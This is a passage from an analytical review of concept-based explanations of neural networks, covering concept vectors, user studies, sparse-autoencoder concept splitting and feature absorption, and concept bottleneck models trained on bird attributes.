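| ViT (images) | 0.62 / 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.15 / 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.09 | 55% / 87% / 91% |

The models clearly do better than chance, even for sport. Tětková and colleagues report that unrelated pairs won only about 10 per cent of their triplets, but this is not separate evidence, because every triplet contains two unrelated pairs. If the right pair wins 80 per cent of the time, the other two must average 10 per cent each.

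The image models' agreement with WordNet is less surprising because they were trained on ImageNet, which takes its categories from WordNet. The language models show the same pattern without that connection, so the training categories can't be the whole explanation.

In all four models, sport is the least coherent group. Tětková and colleagues suggest this is because sport is a broader concept. Its graph has the most branches, and half of its first-level sub-concepts have several sub-concepts of their own, whereas the other two graphs have only two or three such branches.

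Uneven data doesn't seem to explain why sport did worse with text. The researchers accepted sub-concepts with as few as 50 examples, and vectors from so few examples are noisy, which lowers their similarity. But in the dataset sizes they print, cycling has 8,688 sentences and gymnastics 530, whereas "tow truck" has 55 and "minivan" 157. If a lack of examples were the main problem, the motor vehicles should have done worst with text, but they did about as well as fruit. These are only a few of the sub-concepts, so confirming this would require the sizes of all the sets.

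Noise from the negatives doesn't explain the gap either. The "sport" vector varied most when the negatives changed, so we can correct for this by dividing the similarity within each group by the similarity under new negatives. This gives 0.46 for sport, 0.64 for fruit and 0.60 for motor vehicles in RoBERTa, and 0.25, 0.41 and 0.52 in ViT. The correction is rough because it uses the noise of the main concepts and ignores variation in the positive examples, but sport is still clearly the lowest in both models.

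The triplet test may put sport at a further disadvantage. Bicycle races take place on roads, so a "cycling" vector may be more similar to a vehicle vector than to the "gymnastics" vector. This can't explain the low similarity within the sport group, which doesn't depend on the other groups.

A more serious difficulty is that fruits and motor vehicles are physical objects, while sports are activities. Photographs of an activity show people, equipment and places, all of which can look different from one sport to the next. With only three main concepts, we can't tell whether sport is less coherent because it is broad or because it is an activity. Testing a narrow activity such as cycling, divided into its own sub-concepts, and a broad class of objects such as tools would distinguish the two explanations.

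The number of branches is also a doubtful measure of breadth, since it partly reflects how much detail the lexicographers recorded. In the image experiments, fruit had 39 sub-concepts and sport had 43, yet their similarities differed greatly. If we instead call a concept broad because its sub-concepts have dissimilar vectors, the explanation becomes circular.

Whichever explanation is right, a "sport" vector represents individual sports less well than a "fruit" vector represents individual fruits. In later layers, examples of sub-concepts often fell within the CARs of their main concepts. This is partly expected, because the examples of a main concept can include those of its sub-concepts. When Tětková and colleagues ran the same test with CAVs, the results fluctuated so much from layer to layer that they consider CAVs more stable as directions than as classifiers.

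### What the choice of an entry secures

Explanations vary with the examples used to define a concept. If an explanation helps only when its examples show what the user was asking about, then the user should control the definition. This argument seems right, but it doesn't follow that choosing an entry in a graph gives the user enough control.

The procedure does prevent some mistakes, since a user who chose the building meaning will not get an explanation based on dance music. It also makes the choice between "building" and "cottage" explicit, and other people can see from the identifier which meaning was used.

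However, it doesn't determine which kinds of houses are pictured. An archive connected to an encyclopedia probably has more pictures of historic and remarkable houses than an estate agent's listings do, so the agent could choose the right entry and still get an explanation for the wrong kind of house.

Two people can also choose the same entry and mean different things by it. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) call such differences conceptual misalignment when they matter for a shared task. In their example, a client asks for a poster that is "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client imagines bold shapes and little text, while an AI system produces bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the words. Subramonyam and colleagues describe a person's interpretation by the attributes that seem relevant, the preferred value of each, the relations and constraints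 among them, and their priorities. A position in a hierarchy of classes captures very little of this, so choosing a broader or narrower class than "house" won't help someone whose idea of a house depends mainly on whether a family lives there.

Some users don't start with a settled meaning. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) deals with subjective visual concepts that the person who wants them, called the concept owner, may still be defining. The owner rates images and comments on them. A language model then has to work out what the owner wants to clarify, and is instructed not to generalize too far beyond the feedback. The "house" procedure also lets users change their minds when they see the pictures, but they can only choose other entries, not reword the definition.

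Tětková and colleagues do not test whether their procedure helps people. They report no user study, and they themselves chose the three main concepts for the experiments. They say they are less interested in specific explanations than in whether the vectors exist and are stable, so they don't show how an explanation changes when a user moves from "building" to "cottage". Their results support the claim that the procedure produces usable data, but the support for the claim that these data reflect the user's intentions comes from the procedure's design.

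### How many concepts people can handle

A user could avoid the vagueness of "sport" by replacing it with its sub-concepts, but for images there are 43 of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with explanations of different lengths. Their 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images for each class instead.

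Each participant in the concept groups looked at ten pictures and marked which of the listed concepts were present. The program used the answers to score four scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the model had predicted. The researchers included only pictures for which the dataset's concept labels would give the model's predicted scene the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept as the dataset does would have found the right answer.

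| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognized | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The middle column of percentages is recall, the share of the concepts in a picture that participants marked as present. Participants spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8 but only 1.4 when there were 32, so haste may explain part of the decline. The longer lists may also contain smaller or less familiar objects. Some misses may be disagreements about meaning, since a participant who doesn't count a stool as a "chair" is scored the same as one who overlooks it.

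For the concept groups, the last column gives the scene with the highest score according to the participant's own markings. All the figures are well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but concepts had hardly any advantage over example images. The standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points. If they describe differences between participants and the groups were about equal in size, the gap between 64.8 and 60.0 per cent is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

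Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based mostly on what participants preferred. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and saw how many predictions each version explained correctly, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6 per cent chose 64. Accuracy in the prediction task was practically the same from 8 to 32 concepts, and the task didn't include longer lists. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have other preferences, and someone debugging a model might gladly read 43 separate scores for sports.

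In *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) had crowd workers supply concepts for a dataset, and varied the granularity of the features and the context in which the examples appeared. People estimated the model's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine granularity. This supports letting users adjust the granularity, though a balance that helps people predict outputs may not suit someone looking for a shortcut that concerns only one sub-concept.

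### Whether people notice breadth in the examples

The "house" procedure depends on users noticing from the pictures when the concept is too broad or too narrow. Two experiments on railway safety give some reason to doubt that they will. In both, a simulated AI system judged whether a person near the tracks was in danger, and participants saw five images that supposedly showed what the system had recognized.

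In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate the system from 0 to 100. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, a precise set showed other people walking on tracks. A broader set showed people doing various things on tracks, and a set with the wrong action showed only people standing on them. Müller expected the broader sets to score as well as the precise ones, because they preserve the features relevant to danger. The average ratings were 62.8 for precise sets, 54.8 for broader ones and 56.6 for those with the wrong action. Sets in which people's relation to the tracks varied averaged 39.9.

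The participants also labelled the sets, mentioning an action in 55.6 per cent of their labels for the precise sets, 36.8 per cent for the broader ones and 35.1 per cent for those with the wrong action. A label such as "person on tracks" could thus naturally describe both pictures that all showed people standing and pictures that showed a mixture of activities. If users of a concept tool describe pictures in the same way, they might approve a set of examples much narrower than the word they have in mind. However, Müller asked what the system had seen and how well it had done its job, not how broad the concept was. People may pay more attention to breadth when they choose the examples themselves.

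The follow-up, reported by Müller and Klausing (2026) in *When more precision is worse*, tested the effect of the background, which should have been irrelevant. It showed 59 people sets of concept images whose backgrounds either matched the classified picture or varied. An instruction video had warned them that concept images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the system will recognize other pictures. Even so, the average ratings were 55.0 for matching backgrounds and 53.6 for varied ones, not a significant difference. For 40 participants, the two ratings differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and only 5 preferred varied ones.

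Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features in the pictures matter for danger, which is an easier question than what the system had learned. Someone checking examples of "house" would make a similar mistake if they ignored the lawn in every picture because lawns have nothing to do with being a house, even though the vector would include the lawn. Neither railway study tested safety experts or used a real model, so the results are a reason to be cautious about unaided inspection but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

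Other recent studies measure how well people understand finished explanations. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants described concepts in one or two words, and the researchers calculated how similar the descriptions of the same concept were. This measures whether people agree on a name, but it may miss differences in breadth, because "dog" and "poodle" would probably count as similar. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses breadth more directly, since its 100 participants also rated whether the labels were as specific as what the images showed. Neither study had participants start with a concept of their own.

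People and a model may draw different conclusions from concepts even when they use the same words for them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model that reported 22 clinical concepts for each skin lesion. The doctors could change the concept values with sliders and see whether the diagnosis changed. Seven of them made 93 changes, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. Some of the changes were small or exploratory, so not all of them should have altered it. In this study and a larger one on the card game blackjack, however, corrections often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh the concepts as people do. This suggests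 that users need more than an agreed definition of each concept.

None of these studies let people define a concept, get an explanation and check whether it answered their question. A direct test could use a network with a known behaviour, such as responding to tree houses but not to other houses, and compare how many people discover it using the graph with how many do so using an ordinary image search. People who chose "house" and tried nothing narrower could easily be misled, because a few tree houses among the positive examples might be enough to give "house" a high TCAV score.

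## Splitting broad concepts into narrower ones

A person who picks "house" in a knowledge graph might never think to try "tree house". An algorithm could search the model for narrower concepts instead, and people would also not have to label every kind of house. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, propose such a method, called Concept Splitting. It needs only broad labels, such as "contains vegetables", to look for sub-concepts such as "contains onions".

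### From a broad label to candidate sub-concepts

The method starts with a concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept by a list of numbers, or embedding, rather than a single score. For each concept, the network computes one embedding c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the network passes on the mixture

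c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

and a linear layer predicts the answer from the mixtures for all concepts. Hill and colleagues use embeddings of 16 numbers. That is enough room for more than a yes or a no, so the embedding for "contains vegetables" may differ between onions and carrots even though nobody labelled either.

To find such differences, Hill and colleagues run the trained model on its training images and collect the embeddings for one concept. They split these embeddings by whether the model detects the concept in the image, and train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This network learns, without concept labels, to represent each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, labelled "present" for the images that activate it and "absent" for all others. The group in which the model doesn't detect the concept can yield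 sub-concepts that occur only when the broad one is absent, such as the digits 0 to 3 for the concept "greater than three". Hill and colleagues then use the old and new labels to train a hierarchical model that builds each broad concept from its sub-concepts.

How far the algorithm sets the granularity here is debatable. The dictionaries have 12,288 features, of which about 32 are active for a typical image. These default settings constrain the result very little, because a list of 16 numbers can be rewritten exactly with fewer than 32 features. Hill and colleagues select from the features with a "concept bank", a list of narrower concepts that they withheld from the first model. They match each concept in the bank to the feature with the highest AUC, provided it exceeds 0.7, and leave the unmatched features out of both the evaluation and the hierarchical model. So in these experiments, people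 still decided that fruit should divide into apples and pears. A user without a bank would have to look at the images that activate each feature and judge which features to keep.

### Apples and fruit

For a controlled test, Hill and colleagues generated PseudoKitchens, 12,000 realistic pictures of kitchens in which the ingredients for one of ten recipes lie on the worktops. The model has to name the recipe. It learns the broad concepts "fruit", "vegetables" and "pasta", along with ingredients that belong to no group, such as garlic. The bank contains the twelve ingredients in the groups. The researchers ran similar tests on four other datasets, and compared the results with a control, a hierarchical model of the same shape that had only the broad labels:

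| Dataset | Example of a broad concept | Example of a sub-concept | AUC, control | AUC, Concept Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | First digit is above 3 | First digit is 6 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | Polygon | Square | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Birds | Light wing | White wing | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Animals | Patterned | Stripes | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PseudoKitchens | Fruit | Apple | 0.75 | 0.88 |

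The extra detail reduced accuracy only slightly. In PseudoKitchens, the hierarchical model predicted the correct recipe for 65 per cent of the pictures, compared with 66 per cent for the original concept embedding model and 67 per cent for a network without concepts.

An AUC of 0.88 sounds like good evidence that the model can tell apples from other fruit. But Hill and colleagues appear to calculate it over all test pictures, most of which contain no fruit at all, so merely detecting fruit already earns a high score. For a detector that is either on or off, with true and false positive rates t and f,

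AUC = ½ + (t − f)/2

Suppose a detector responds to every picture with fruit, whether or not the fruit is an apple. Three of the ten recipes contain fruit: fruit salad, smoothies and banana bread. If the first two include apples 60 per cent of the time, then out of 100 pictures 12 show apples, 18 show only other fruit and 70 show no fruit. The detector responds to all 12 pictures with apples (t = 1) and to 18 of the 88 without (f = 18/88 = 0.20), so its AUC for "apple" is 0.90. The same calculation for all twelve ingredients, with the same assumption about how often a recipe includes each member of a group, also gives an average of 0.90.

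A real network doesn't detect the groups perfectly, so the reported 0.88 may still partly reflect an ability to tell apples from pears. The control's much lower score suggests that the new labels added something. But to know how well the model separates the two fruits, we would need the AUC among pictures that contain fruit.

The digit results are more convincing. If the digits 0 to 6 are equally common, a detector that only separates digits above 3 from the rest has an AUC of 0.83 for each of 4, 5 and 6 and 0.75 for each of the others, or 0.79 on average. Concept Splitting reached 0.93, so it must have found something narrower than the broad label.

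Hill and colleagues also corrected the model's sub-concepts by hand, as a user could, and checked whether its answers improved. Accuracy generally rose, though some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On PseudoKitchens and the bird data, the hierarchical model gained more accuracy than a concept embedding model with the same sub-concepts.

The choice of algorithm also affects which narrower concepts can be found. Hill and colleagues tried replacing the sparse autoencoder with clustering, which put each image's embedding in only one cluster. This raised the AUC for the birds from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowered it for PseudoKitchens from 0.88 to 0.86. One possible reason is that a wing is usually either white or yellow, whereas a kitchen can contain both an apple and a pear. Clustering has to assign that kitchen to a cluster for apples, for pears or for a combination, while a sparse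 autoencoder can activate a feature for each fruit.

### Naming what the algorithm found

For ImageNet, Hill and colleagues had no bank, so they asked people. They took 55 broad concepts, such as "plant" and "vehicle", from WordNet and split them. To name a sub-concept, a program used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. Twenty volunteers, mainly students, colleagues, friends and relatives, then answered two kinds of question:

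| Question | Yes | No | Not sure | The same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the discovered sub-concept an example of the broad concept? | 60.6% | 27.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Is a random word an example of the broad concept? | 3.8% | 91.3% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Does an image labelled with the sub-concept show it? | 54.8% | 38.7% | 6.5% | – |
| Does a random image show it? | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.2% | – |

Hill and colleagues report that people found 67.9 per cent of the names related to the broad concept, counting answers of "the same" as well as "yes". But a name that means the same as the broad concept is a failure for a user who wants a narrower one, so 60.6 per cent, which counts only "yes", is the fairer figure.

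Random words and random images are also weak baselines. Suppose a feature responds to an arbitrary selection of vehicles, the program names it "truck", and a quarter of the vehicle pictures show trucks. People would then answer "yes" for 25 per cent of its images, far more than for random ones, although the feature doesn't separate trucks from other vehicles. Comparing its images with other pictures of vehicles would be a harder test. On the other hand, people may answer "no" because of the name rather than the feature, since a consistent feature may have no single English word that describes it.

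Hill and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to find meaningful concepts. Because 38.7 per cent of the image labels were rejected, a user can't treat a discovered sub-concept as an explanation without looking at its images.

### Adding levels, and letting the user draw the boundary

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik extended the method in *Digging Deeper* (2026) so that it can split "fruit" into "apple" and "apple" into "red apple". The new autoencoder gives each feature its own small dictionary. A feature in the "apple" dictionary can be active only when "apple" is, so the narrower concept can't come to include red peppers.

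In a new version of PseudoKitchens with several variants of each ingredient, the average AUC was 0.80 for the ingredients and 0.79 for the variants. Most of the variants in the bank had a match in every run. Recipe accuracy was 58 per cent, close to the two-level model's 57 per cent. The AUC for "red apple" has the same weakness as the one for "apple", since a model can score well by detecting apples of any colour. The design allows any number of levels, but the depth of the hierarchy was again a human choice, which the researchers set at two levels of discovered concepts.

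A user can also define a broad concept, label some of the narrower concepts within it, and leave the algorithm to find others. Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, divide a layer into groups of axes, one group for each broad concept, such as the colour of a bird's nape. Some axes in the group have labels, such as "white" or "red", and at least one is free. When a training picture has only the broad label, the method strengthens whichever axis in the group already responds most. In one test, the pictures included blue napes but there was no label for blue, and the free axis came to respond to birds that shared a colouring none of the labels covered. This is encouraging, but blue was the only colour deliberately left unlabelled, so the algorithm didn't have to decide how finely to divide what the labels left out. The labelled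 axes had problems too, as some of the top pictures for "green nape" showed green leaves in the background.

### One neuron at two levels

Changing the concepts given to an algorithm can change its explanation, even if the algorithm and the pictures stay the same. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* demonstrates this with a neuron in a ResNet50 trained to recognize bird species. The method searches for a combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", whose location in the pictures best overlaps with the neuron's activity. Another model outlines the concepts in the pictures, so the user can supply any list of words.

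With a list of shapes, colours and species, the explanation was that the neuron recognizes certain species and coloured birds. With a list of body parts, the explanation was that it recognizes specific parts of these birds. Searching both lists together produced the explanation with the highest overlap.

An invented example shows how such results fit together. Suppose the neuron is active over an area of 100 units, all of it on the heads of red birds. In the same pictures, red birds cover 400 units, heads cover 300, and the heads of red birds cover 110. The overlap scores, calculated as in NetDissect, are:

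| Concepts available | Best explanation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole birds | Red bird | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| Parts | Head | 100/300 = 0.33 |
| Both | Red bird and head | 100/110 = 0.91 |

The combined explanation is plainly the best description of this neuron, but its higher score alone isn't enough to show that. A search with both lists can return any explanation that a search with one list can, so it never scores lower unless a shortcut in the search makes it miss the best explanation. Adding more and narrower concepts will therefore tend to raise the score, whether or not the user needs them.

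Differences in granularity can also look like disagreements. One neuron in a scene classifier was labelled "CD player" when people drew the outlines and "video player" when a model drew them, probably for the same kind of object. The paper compared the two kinds of outline and estimates that granularity affected 12 per cent of the concepts.

### How the size of a dictionary sets granularity

Researchers use sparse autoencoders most often on language models, where they typically train one on all the activations of a layer without any broad labels. The autoencoder turns activations x into feature values f and back into an approximation x̂:

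f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where the function σ sets most of the values to zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S is a penalty that grows with the active features and λ sets its weight. The length of f is the size of the dictionary, and the user chooses it before training.

A small dictionary must use its features for things that come up often, so they tend to be broad. A larger one has room for narrower features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

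Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split old features or also add new ones. They moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, both trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. If the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error falls, the feature brings new information, and if it rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and now counts it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. When they compared an autoencoder of 1,536 features with one half its size, 657 of the larger one's features fell below this threshold. One responded to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar feature. A small dictionary can thus miss a concept, so a user who doesn't find a concept there can't conclude that the model lacks it.

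Larger dictionaries have a different problem. They may combine separate concepts into one feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so they have a lower sparsity penalty even though they add no information.

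To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 broader features. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

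This is good evidence that many narrow features have recognizable broader parts. It is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only the sum of its parts, because the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The parts also depend on the size of the second dictionary, which someone also had to choose.

### A bird feature that ignores penguins

The penalty can also leave a broad feature inactive on some inputs it should cover. For example, a layer might have three activations, which record respectively whether a picture shows a bird, a penguin or an eagle. A sparrow gives (1, 0, 0), a penguin (1, 1, 0) and an eagle (1, 0, 1). Of 100 bird pictures, 25 show penguins, 15 show eagles and 60 show other birds.

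A small dictionary has one feature for birds, with the direction (1, 0, 0). A large dictionary could keep it and add (0, 1, 0) for penguins and (0, 0, 1) for eagles, so that a penguin activates both "bird" and "penguin". But it could also use (1, 1, 0) for penguins and (1, 0, 1) for eagles. Each of these contains the bird part already, so "bird" can stay inactive for both. The autoencoder only has to compute

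bird = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 1 for a sparrow and 0 for a penguin or an eagle. Both large dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, but the second needs fewer active features:

| Dictionary | Bird features used across all pictures | Average active per picture | Pictures that activate "bird" | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Large, "bird" kept whole | 3 | 1.4 | 100 | 0 |
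| Large, "bird" with holes | 3 | 1 | 60 | 0 |

Depending on the dictionary, we count one or three concepts that the same model uses for birds, and 1 or 1.4 for a typical picture. Counts from real autoencoders need similar care, because in the GPT-2 experiments the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 features, but the average number active at once rose only from 35 to 42.

The gaps in what a feature covers matter more than the counts. Someone who looks at pictures that activate "bird" in the last dictionary sees only birds and has no reason to doubt the name. But if they switch the feature off to test whether the model needs "bird" to recognize an animal, nothing changes for penguins, because the feature was already off on those pictures. They could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat penguins as birds.

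In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how well features of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma language models identify the first letters of words, a task with clear right answers. They compared the features with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labeled activations. The features varied widely in how well they identified first letters, and no autoencoder matched the probes. In a case study, a feature that appeared to track a letter failed to activate, while another feature carried the information about the letter and influenced the model's output. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Adjusting the autoencoders' settings reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

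*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same tests and describes them step by step. A probe first finds the direction for a letter. A second probe, limited to a few features, then selects those that best identify the letter, and the test counts the words for which they fail. The test for splitting checks whether an additional feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

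F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

In the invented dictionary with holes, "bird" alone has P = 1 and R = 0.6, so F1 = 0.75. Adding "penguin" raises R to 0.85 and F1 to 0.92, so the test would detect a split. Both tests need someone to define the broad concept in advance. They can show that "bird" misses penguins only because we already count penguins as birds.

### Is there a correct level?

Leask and colleagues call a set of a network's basic units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. Finding such a set would settle arguments about granularity, since every user would start from the same list. In their experiments, small sparse autoencoder dictionaries were incomplete and large ones contained combinations, which counts against an earlier conjecture that a large enough sparse autoencoder would produce a canonical set. They studied only two language models and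 one method, so they leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them. The search continues with *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a framework based on an "atomic interpretable unit", and *Tree SAE*, which tries to build hierarchies into the autoencoder.

The opposing view is that the right level depends on the purpose. As a working rule, Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. However, users may keep the one that gives the explanation they expected. A user who tries five dictionaries and reports only the one with a clear "bird" feature has learned little about the model.

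Each view seems partly right in the kitchen examples. Fruit salads and smoothies can contain any fruit, so a model that has learned the recipes should give the same answer when a pear replaces an apple. "Fruit" is narrow enough to explain those answers. Banana bread needs a banana, so "fruit" is too broad to explain answers about it. We can check whether the model follows these rules by swapping the fruit. An explanation is too broad if it groups things that change the model's answer in different ways, regardless of what the user prefers.

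But that fact determines the right level of detail for only one output. Explaining the same model requires "banana" for one recipe and "fruit" for another, and a user who wants to know whether the model can recognize apples at all needs "apple", even if no recipe depends on it. Similarly, in the coloured shapes example, the six simple features completely describe an output that adds one amount for blue and another for square. If the output responds only when a shape is both, the user also needs "blue square".

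## Bird attributes: when a model's concept differs from the meaning of its label

Choosing between "fruit" and "banana" only helps if the model's "banana" refers to bananas. The sub-concepts that Hill and colleagues discovered got their names after training, so the names clearly needed checking. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, people label the pictures before training and each label gets its own unit in the network, so it is natural to assume that the unit means what the label says.

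Researchers have tested this assumption most often on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual version has 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "grey legs" or "black eyes".

### A model that people can correct

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. In these models, a detector g gives a picture x a concept score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. A head f, often a simple linear classifier, then predicts the species from those scores. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the head receives only the scores, not the picture.

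Developers can train the detector on the attribute labels and the head afterwards, or train both together by minimizing

L(species) + λL(attributes)

where the two terms penalize wrong species and wrong attributes, and λ sets the weight of the attributes. Joint training often makes the answers more accurate. It also rewards the detector for putting anything that helps to identify the species into the concept scores, whether or not it belongs there.

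This design is attractive because people can correct the scores. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird that the paper's model misclassified as a shiny cowbird. Five separately trained detectors scored "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Someone who has never heard of either species can look at the legs, enter 0 or 1 and let the head recalculate.

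This only works if the head uses the score in the way the person reads it. Suppose a head prefers species A to species B when

3 × (red wing) − 2 × (curved beak)

is positive. For a bird with brown wings, the detector gives "red wing" 0.9 and "curved beak" 0.8, so the result is +1.1 and the model answers A. A user sees the brown wings and changes 0.9 to 0. The result is now −1.6 and the answer B. If the detector misjudged the wing, the user has probably fixed a mistake. But suppose the "red wing" unit really responds to a tail pattern that only species A has, and this bird is a brown-winged female of that species. Then the original answer was right, and a truthful correction has spoiled it.

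### Labels that describe a species

The CUB labels make it likely that a model's concept will differ from the label's apparent meaning. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. If most photographs of red-winged blackbirds show males, the brown females are also labelled as having red wings. A bird standing in tall grass is labelled with a leg colour even if its legs are hidden. The label "red wing" therefore means something like "belongs to a species that usually has red wings", and a model can predict it well by recognizing the species. This may also be easier than recognizing the wing colour, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found bird attributes much harder to learn than species.

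The first warnings came soon after concept bottleneck models were introduced. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual attributes. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs. This happened with every saliency method they used, whether they trained the model's two parts together or independently. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reached the same conclusion and noted that the 2020 version of CUB contains incorrect attribute labels. Its sequel, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), warns that the data may be at fault rather than the architecture. It recommends labeling each picture individually and marking a concept as present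 only if it is visible.

Two results from 2026 show how much the labels matter. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave their trained heads the majority-vote attributes instead of the detector's scores, the heads classified the species correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the attributes people recorded for each picture reach only about 37 per cent accuracy. Published bottleneck models typically exceed 70 per cent, so they must be getting information about the species that the picture-by-picture attributes don't supply.

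However, that information could still come from the beak. Annotators make mistakes, and a detector that judges beaks more reliably than they do could exceed 37 per cent. The gap shows that the annotations can't account for the accuracy, but it doesn't show which part of the picture the detector relies on.

### Swapping detectors and hiding parts

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested whether a detector encodes information in a way that only its own head can use. They trained five models separately and connected each detector to the heads of the other four. If a detector encodes species information in its "grey legs" score this way, the other heads will not be able to use it.

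On artificial pictures of coloured shapes with five classes, the test worked as intended. These are the results for ordinary joint training:

| Weight λ of the concept labels | Correct answers with own head | Correct answers with another head | Concept scores that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

When training puts little weight on the concept labels, the model's answers are still almost perfect, but its concept scores match the labels about as often as a coin toss would. Training each detector with five heads, each given a random selection of the scores, raised accuracy after swapping from 26 to 49 per cent at λ = 0.1.

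On the birds, with λ = 1, swapping reduced average accuracy only from 70.7 to 70.2 per cent. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez classed an attribute as unreliable if its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on birds with and without the attribute) was below 0.6 or its result was no better than chance. None of the 112 attributes met either criterion, and the mean balanced accuracy was 0.91. These results are good evidence against private codes in a well-supervised model.

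It is not evidence that the detectors look at legs to judge legs. All five learned from the same pictures and the same species-level labels, so they could all have learned the same shortcut, and then their heads would be interchangeable too. Nor does the high agreement with the labels help. Imagine a detector that only recognizes species and looks up the attributes in a table. It names the right species for 70.7 per cent of the birds, and otherwise picks one that shares 85 per cent of the attributes. Its scores match the labels in

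0.707 + 0.293 × 0.85 = 95.6 per cent

of cases. The real detectors managed 95.7 per cent.

Finding out where the evidence lies requires changing the picture. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025, revised 2026), Huang, Lai and Yue give an example with a green violetear, a species of hummingbird. When they hid the parts of the bird that several attributes refer to, the scores for some of those attributes rose. The model's predictions for two of the four attributes shown became wrong, yet it still named the species correctly. This example is a single picture, chosen to illustrate the problem.

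Their systematic test hid the background instead:

| Model | Integrity score | Attributes correct | Attributes correct, background hidden | Species correct | Species correct, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.50 | 90.8% | 85.3% | 65.3% | 36.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.36 | 91.5% | 86.1% | 68.8% | 35.4% |
| Bottleneck with grouped filters | 0.62 | 90.6% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 40.2% |

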